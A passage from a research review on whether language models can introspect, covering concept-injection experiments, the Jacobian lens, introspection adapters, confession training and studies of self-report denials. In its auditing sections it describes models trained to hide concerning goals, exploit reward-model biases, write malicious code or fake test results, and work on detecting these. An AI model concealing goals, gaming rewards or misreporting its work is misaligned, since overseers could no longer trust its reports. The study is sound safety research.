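Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in a 2026 study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which gave models falsehoods that contradicted what they had learned, such as that the capital of France is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon's team measured how strongly each belief showed up in the activations, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time for the true belief and 54 per cent for the false one. Classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did as well or slightly better.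 Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on how common the names are, because models' beliefs tend to be firmer about things that appear often in their training data.

A classifier's success shows only that a model could have used the input. The experiment with shuffled labels is better evidence that the model did use it, because the model failed once the input no longer helped. Even so, a model might fail to learn an arbitrary division of its activations from a list of examples and still be able to report on the states it normally uses.

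### Unusual prompts that pass for injections

Concept injection avoids this problem because the text is the same with or without an injection. Singh and colleagues object instead that every injection trial in Lindsey's experiment also puts the model in an unusual state, so the model could answer correctly just by detecting that something is odd.

To separate the two, they added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some correct detections and few false alarms, but both also frequently reported an injection on the gaslight trials.

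If a model has just read that it is obsessed with apples, and it can only report an injected thought or nothing, it might reasonably report an injected thought. Singh and colleagues therefore let models choose between a change to the prompt, a change to their activations, and no change. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose a change to its activations, while Qwen mostly chose no change. Gemma 3 27B also failed, although it had largely reproduced Lindsey's result. Macar and colleagues traced the evidence carriers and gates in this same model, so that mechanism may well respond to odd prompts as well as to injections.

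An oddity in the text doesn't always prompt a report. When Zou and colleagues replaced one of their ten words with the name of the concept and injected nothing, the models rarely pointed to it. But a strange word in a list disturbs a model much less than an instruction to be obsessed with something.

A model that cannot tell a prompt from an injection might still be able to introspect, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. It might detect its own state without knowing what caused it, just as a woman may know that she is uneasy without knowing whether the cause is a letter or a bad night's sleep. The experiment does show that when these models report an injection, they are not responding specifically to changes in their activations.

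### Detecting a state and representing it

Singh and colleagues' analogy with reflective programs requires what they call second-order computation, in which a model's report comes from a representation about another of its representations, such as "my normal processing has changed". They compare a mere detector to the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the temperature changes. Saying that the strip represents temperature doesn't help explain how it works unless something uses the strip as a stand-in for temperature.

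Singh and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that would support a second-order account. A representation of abnormal processing should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Other parts of the model should use it, for example to make an answer more cautious. Researchers should also be able to separate it from whatever cue normally triggers it. For example, if the supposed monitor responds to unusually large activations, they could test it with large activations and no injection, and with an injection that leaves activation size unchanged. Singh and colleagues admit that they have no decisive test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. They also admit that even a model that passed their three-way test might not have such a representation.

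Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection. Under Lindsey's criteria, a model has introspective access to a change if its report depends on the change, this dependence is internal to the network, and the report involves more than translating the change directly into words. They think their models meet the last condition, because the gate heads can block a report even when the router heads supply the location.

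The two sides disagree more about what to call the models' behavior than about what the models do, and a reliable detector would be useful whatever it is called. But the third kind of evidence also matters in practice, because a detector that responds to a cue will give wrong answers whenever the cue doesn't match the state, and the gaslight prompts show that this can easily happen.

### States that a model can put into words

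A model can report a state only if the state is able to influence its words. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a way to find the states that can. They call it the Jacobian lens. For a given layer, they calculate

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

which measures how much a small change in the activations h at that layer changes the activations at the last layer, where the model chooses its words. They average this over a thousand texts, and over the current word and all later ones. A state that affects the next word in one particular text therefore counts for little, while one that makes the model generally more disposed to say a certain word counts for a lot. Multiplying a model's activations by J and converting the result into words gives a short list of what the model is ready to talk about.

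When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 only counted. But the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". The progress markers were not in the prompt or the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues call the activations that can be built from a small number of these word directions the J-space. When they suppressed the J-space, models could still write fluently and understand their input, but they struggled with more complex reasoning. Most features in a model's activations lie outside the J-space. The J-space also works only in some layers, since the lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the network and little except the next word in the last few layers.

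The researchers compare this to the global workspace theory of the brain, in which many processes run separately and a person can report only the few contents that reach a shared workspace. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader who can describe a plan to go shopping but not how their brain is controlling their breathing. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, describe the J-space more cautiously as a "reportable subframe" in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They wrote it after several exchanges with Lindsey, during which Anthropic's researchers ran further tests, so their assessment is not entirely independent.

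If this picture is right, much of what influences a model's behaviour cannot be learned by asking it, however honest or well trained it is. This would help explain why the Qwen models in Atkinson and colleagues' experiment could act on preferences they could not describe. But the boundary between reportable and unreportable states is uncertain, because the basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word. A state may seem unreportable only because it takes a phrase to express.

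Models also leave out things that they could put into words. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that tended to write malicious code. Such words can appear in the lens when the model's output does not mention them. They give an investigator clues but do not establish the model's goals, because a model that is ready to produce the word "reward" might be about to write that it wants reward or that it does not.

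### From disturbances to goals

Concept-injection experiments provide limited evidence about whether models can detect their own goals. An injected concept such as bread is temporary and does not belong in the context, and the mechanisms that researchers have found respond to activations that depart from what is normal. A goal that a model acquired in training would be part of what is normal for it. These mechanisms might therefore detect a newly injected goal but miss one that has shaped the model's behaviour all along.

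Lederman and Mahowald's results raise the further possibility that a model could tell that one of its goals had changed, but not what the new goal was. This would give its developers a useful warning, but the model's own guess about the goal might be no more informative than "apple", so they would still need to examine its behaviour or activations to find out what it was trying to do.

One result connects the two kinds of self-knowledge. In 2025, Atticus Wang and colleagues made a model risk-seeking by training only a single vector that they added to its activations, and the model could sometimes describe its new tendency. Lindsey takes this as a sign that models report their tendencies partly through mechanisms like those that detect injected concepts. Macar and colleagues say only that the mechanisms may be related, and warn that nobody knows whether the circuit they found is involved in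 other kinds of introspection. Lindsey suggests repeating his experiments with vectors for preferences or whole propositions instead of single words. Until someone does, the models that learned to report their attribute weights provide more direct evidence about access to goals, even though those weights described the preferences of fictional characters.

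## Training AI systems to describe themselves

Most of the models in the last section had no training in reporting their own states. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, proposed such training to help find out whether AI systems have desires, pain or other states that would make it matter morally how people treat them. A model that said "I want a glass of water" was probably just imitating human writing, so they suggested training models on questions about themselves whose answers researchers could check, such as how accurate the model is on a certain subject, or which part of a prompt most influenced its answer. They hoped that the model would learn to consult its internal states, and would keep doing so when asked questions that nobody could check, such as whether it wanted anything.

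Researchers could test part of this hope by leaving some kinds of question out of the training. For example, a model might learn to answer questions about its uncertainty and then be asked what its activations represent. Perez and Long also wanted to keep the model from getting the answers in other ways, by removing documents about it from its training data and limiting how much it could reason in writing. They would also train a second copy only on questions about the outside world. If the first copy was much more likely than the second to say that it had desires, the difference could not come from the documents both were trained on. Perez and Long were not confident that any of this would work.

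### No answer key for goals

Each training example needs a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. Developers know whether their model can accept images, so they can label that question correctly. They can't reliably label "What are you trying to achieve?" because they would need to already know the model's goals, which is what they are trying to find out. If they use the answer they believe, they train the model to repeat their belief, whether or not it is true. They also can't write a label for a latent variable that has no name.

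A model that has learned to consult its own states and a model that has learned what its developers think of it may give the same answers to every question the developers can check, as with the two reporters for the vault. Testing a model on new kinds of question makes it less likely that the model is just repeating what its developers think, especially if the right answers surprise them. But the developers can only run such tests on questions they can answer.

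Researchers have since looked for labels in states that they can create or measure themselves.

### Injected concepts as labels

A researcher who injects a concept into a model's activations knows the right answer to "Do you detect an injected thought?" In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) used such known answers to train a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. He injected one of 40 concepts only at the last token (a word or part of a word) of the prompt, and trained the model to reply that it detected an injected thought about that concept. In an equal number of examples, he injected nothing and trained the model to reply that it detected no injected thought. He varied the wording of the question and the strength of the injection so that the model could not succeed by memorising one prompt or one injection strength.

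Before training, the model named the right concept in 1 of 240 trials and gave 4 false alarms in 60 trials without an injection. After training, it gave no false alarms and detected 95 per cent of injections of 20 concepts not used in training. It named 85 per cent of these concepts correctly at the weakest strength and 55 per cent at the strongest, where it often got stuck repeating "I detect". Its naming accuracy averaged 70 per cent over all four strengths, only 7.5 percentage points below its score on the concepts used in training.

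The 85 per cent figure comes from only 20 new concepts, so the true rate could be anywhere from 64 to 95 per cent. The skill clearly carried over to new concepts, but these were of the same kind as the old ones and were injected in the same way and at the same layer. The 60 trials without an injection used ordinary questions about the model's state, not odd prompts like those that fooled the models Singh and colleagues tested.

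The model had to choose between "I detect" and "I do not detect" before it named the concept, so it can't have worked out the answer from its own words. But the training supplied both sentences, so the phrase "injected thought" is no evidence that the model represents the concept as one of its own states. Fonseca Rivera accepts that the model may only be matching patterns in its activations.

### Interpretability results as labels

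Researchers can also get labels from the tools they already use to study networks from outside. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) started with features, the recurring patterns that sparse autoencoders find in a model's activations. Researchers have automatically generated descriptions for many features, such as "city names" for one that is active on "Tokyo" and "Paris". Li, Guo and colleagues inserted a feature from Llama 3.1 8B into a model's input in place of a word, and trained the model to produce the feature's description.

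Several models were trained to explain the same Llama model. The table shows how closely their descriptions of new features matched the existing descriptions, as scored by another language model. The last column covers whole activations, which were not part of the training, and gives the correlation between the activity predicted from a description and the actual activity.

| Explainer | Match with existing descriptions (out of 100) | Correlation on whole activations |
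|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to follow instructions | 77 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70 | 0.21 |
| Copying the description of the most similar known feature | 59 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without this training | 40 | 0.43 |

Llama explained its own features better than the Qwen model or a Llama model almost nine times its size could explain them. It also learned faster than Qwen. With less than 1 per cent of the training features, Llama reached 71 per cent of its final score on one measure, while Qwen reached 35 per cent of its final score. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their internals.

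The second and third rows weaken this conclusion, because two close relatives did about as well as the model itself. An explainer seems to do better when its activations are more similar to those it has to explain. After the researchers taught the 70-billion-parameter model to convert the smaller model's activations into its own format, its score for matching descriptions rose from 64 to 74. Song and colleagues tested whether models could predict themselves better than they could predict near-identical models. By that standard, Llama's advantage over less similar models would not count as privileged access. This need not matter to an engineer, who could use a close relative of the model just as well.

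In two further tasks, Qwen3 8B learned to predict how changes to its activations or its prompt would affect its answers. In one, researchers gave it "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and asked whether its answer would change and to what. It was completely right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a Llama model with the same training and 5 per cent for Qwen without that training. The other task used multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the model had to say how its answer would change without the hint. The figures were 83, 58 and 9 per cent. A model can thus learn to identify the kind of influence that reasoning models often leave out of their written reasoning, at least when someone asks about it directly. Llama was the only other model in the main comparison for these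 tasks, so close relatives of Qwen might have done equally well.

The models learned to answer each kind of question separately, so these results do not show that learning to answer one kind helps with another. The labels also describe a fixed copy of the model, while training changes the weights of the model that gives the explanations, so the trained model is, strictly speaking, describing its earlier version.

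### Planted behaviours as labels

Researchers get labels closer to goals by deliberately training behaviours into a model. Plunkett and colleagues trained in attribute weights, and found that training the model to report some weights improved its reports of others. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used hundreds of more varied behaviours. They fine-tuned many copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to behave in a particular way. One copy mentioned tidal pools in any context, another always bought the cheapest home, and another introduced errors when a user asked it to correct spelling.

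They then trained a single adapter that could be attached to any of these copies, so that the copy would describe its own behaviour when asked. Since the same adapter had to produce a different answer in each copy, it could not succeed by memorising one description. A second stage of training made accurate descriptions more likely than invented ones.

The hardest test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have concerning behaviours, such as secretly promoting a country's interests, and not to confess to them. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 59 per cent of the time with the adapter, 53 per cent with the next best tool and 44 per cent with the best tool that reads a model's internals. The lead is modest, but the adapter had never been trained on models that concealed their behaviour.

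Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a copy of the model from the hidden-objective audit, a model that exploits the biases of reward models. Its answers revealed 2 of its 52 biases without the adapter and 16 with it. They never mentioned the objective behind all of the biases, which was to get high scores from reward models, so an auditor would still have had to infer it. The method was also tried on models trained to comply with harmful requests written in code. In 7 of 9 cases, it revealed at least once that the model no longer refused such requests, but the models' answers did not mention the code.

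Another result bears on goals that a model has had all along. The researchers usually plant a behaviour in a copy of the model that the adapter was trained to work with. They also tried planting two behaviours in the original model before training the adapter, so that every copy already had them. The share of answers that reported these behaviours was 8 and 10 per cent, down from 22 and 26 per cent under the usual procedure, and it was zero without an adapter. So a model can report a behaviour it had throughout the adapter's training, but it does so much less often than it reports a recent change.

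The adapter's main weakness is that it tends to make a model claim behaviours from the training set even when the model has none of them. This is especially common in the original model. Adding a hundred copies that played harmless roles, such as a safety-conscious doctor, to the training set cut correct reports of one group of harmful behaviours from about 41 to 26 per cent. The adapter had apparently learned which sorts of answer were likely as well as how to find the answer, which is a serious problem if nobody knows what sort of goal to expect.

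Larger models benefited more from the adapter. In the Qwen3 family, reports of new behaviours from familiar categories were right 38 per cent of the time for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 77 per cent for the one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10 per cent at every size. Even adding a single fixed vector at one layer more than doubled the larger model's rate. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the model already had the information and that the adapter mostly helps the model express it. They leave open whether the model's reports depend on privileged access.

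### Admitting misbehaviour

In December 2025, researchers at OpenAI described a way to train models to admit misbehaviour. After its normal answer, the model writes a "confession" about whether it followed its instructions. The confession earns reward only for honesty, and admitting a fault does not reduce the reward for the answer, so the model has less to gain from hiding one. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 this way and found that it often admitted faults that its answer had concealed, although the training improved its honesty only modestly.

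Here, a person or another model provides the labels by judging whether the confession is true. The judge can often tell from the record of what the model did that it broke an instruction or faked a test result. But the record may not show a goal that has not yet led to misbehaviour, and a judge who missed that goal would reward a confession that left it out.

### Labels that go out of date

Belinda Li (2026), in *Introspective Interpretability*, sets out the goal of this line of research. Li, who led the study that used interpretability results as labels, calls a model introspective if it shows "privileged, causal self-consistency". Self-consistency amounts to faithfulness. The "privileged" condition is close to Song and colleagues' definition of introspection, but it also requires that the outsider get the same amount of training as the model.

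The causal condition goes further than groundedness because it requires a model's behaviour and its description of itself to affect each other. For example, a model that diagnoses patients might tend to agree with whatever diagnosis the user suggests. If further training removed this tendency, the model's description of itself should change too. If developers instead trained it only to say that it ignores users' suggestions, it should start to ignore them. That would give developers a convenient way to control the model, but the model's statement would then be true because they had made it true. Samuel Marks of Anthropic raised another difficulty, which Li accepts. Training that changes a model's behaviour may damage whatever mechanism reports that behaviour.

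One open problem is that learning to explain itself may change a model's behaviour and make the old labels wrong. Many questions are also too easy to require introspection. Anyone can see that "Paris" matters more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of", so a model can learn the right answer without consulting its own states. Nobody yet knows how far skill at one kind of question will help with another. Li adds that people and models may need new words for concepts that only the models have, which is again the problem of unnamed latent variables.

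Geiping keeps labels up to date by reading each one from the model's computation at the moment of training. He compares the skill this teaches to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. His main example comes from models that divide part of each layer into many sub-networks, called experts, and send each word to only a few of them. The model has to answer questions such as which expert in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". The answer is not in the text, but anyone who can see the computation can check it.

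A model might still guess well by learning which expert usually handles "cat". Geiping therefore compared his models with a lookup table that always gives the most common expert for each word and layer. The table below shows results for a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 experts per layer. The ranges cover different versions of the training.

| Question | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
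| Which expert ranked first? | 19% | 62–72% |
| Which word did you most expect, apart from the one that came next? | 14% | 55–68% |
| At which layer did your prediction settle? | 40% | 34–42% |
| What share of the weight did the leading expert get? | 6% | 5–8% |

The models learned to answer the first two questions well but learned almost nothing about the last two. When training changed which expert handled a word, they mostly gave the new answer, so they were not repeating old labels. But when two experts were almost tied, the models could name one of the two but only guess which one had handled the word.

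This work also tests Perez and Long's hope fairly directly, and the result is discouraging. After training, the models were no better at predicting their own answers to hypothetical prompts. Models trained on questions about their next-word predictions reported injected concepts in 21 per cent of trials with an injection, up from none, but they also reported an injected concept in 35 per cent of trials without one. A model trained on all twelve kinds of question detected 12 per cent of injections, with false alarms in 8 per cent of trials without one. These are small models, and larger ones may generalise better. Still, if accuracy about experts does not carry over to another checkable question, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to desires.

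Geiping thinks that most of the questions Perez and Long would train a model on differ in kind from the ones they ultimately care about. Most of the training questions are like asking which expert the model chose: the answer is a fact whether or not the model reports it, and someone else can verify it. The questions they ultimately care about include ones about desires, and on some philosophical views a desire depends partly on how its owner thinks about it.

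### What ordinary training teaches models to say

Developers influence what models say about themselves even without trying to teach introspection. People who rate a model's answers may reward it for denying that it has feelings, and users of a romantic chatbot may reward it for claiming to have them.

DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, measured denials in 115 models from more than 25 providers, with about 40 conversations per model. DeTure first asked the model what creative writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment, then had it respond to that prompt. Finally, the model described what its thinking had been like and rated it on 16 scales, such as "simulated" to "authentic".

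Models denied having preferences in 11 per cent of conversations and denied having experiences in 18 per cent of the final surveys. A model that had denied preferences at the start was about four to six times as likely to deny experiences at the end as one that had not. Rates varied greatly between companies. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models denied each in 82 to 95 per cent of conversations, while Meta's Llama models hardly ever denied either. GPT-5.1 denied preferences in 5 per cent of conversations and experiences in 85 per cent. DeTure infers that denial depends largely on company policy.

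That is plausible, since it is hard to see why having preferences would depend so closely on which company built a model. But DeTure inferred how the models were trained from their answers, without examining the training itself. The study has one human author, an independent researcher who credits Claude as a co-author, and it uses a single dataset. A language model assigned the labels, and people checked a sample. A model could receive the same label for answering that the question is uncertain as for flatly denying that it has preferences. The final survey began by citing research on introspection in language models, which may have made some models more likely to report experiences.

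DeTure goes further and argues that the denials are false, because models that deny having preferences still choose a writing prompt. But a model asked for a prompt can supply one without preferring it to any other, so its choice doesn't show that the denial is false. DeTure also warns that teaching a model to misdescribe itself on this subject may make it less honest on others. Some evidence suggests that training a model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in other ways, but this study did not test whether training it to deny having preferences does so.

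A trained denial and a trained claim are equally weak evidence, and a little probability shows why. When a model makes a report, an observer should update the odds that it has preferences as follows:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | preferences) / P(report | no preferences)

If a company trains its model to deny having preferences 95 per cent of the time, whether or not it has any, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, and the denial should not change anyone's mind. The same is true if a company trains its model to claim preferences 95 per cent of the time regardless. Either statement may be true, but it is evidence only of what the company wanted the model to say. This also applies to a model that says its goal is to be helpful, if training would have produced that sentence whatever its goals were.

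Perez and Long rightly say that inconsistent answers are a reason to distrust a model's report, but thorough training can make answers consistent across different wordings of a question without making them informative. Even a model that had never learned to deny having desires would have read many sentences in which people say what they want, so Llama's lack of denials is no sign that it has preferences. Perez and Long suggest leaving answers about such states out of the feedback that developers use to train models, and filtering or marking text that might bias the model. They expect this to reduce the bias but not remove it.

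Training can also change the state that a model is supposed to report. If developers reward a model both for being truthful and for saying that it has no preferences, it can satisfy both demands only by having none. An honest denial would then not show whether the model had preferences before this training. But Perez and Long think that if the model still reported a preference, despite training that discouraged both the preference and the report, this would be some evidence that the original model had it too.
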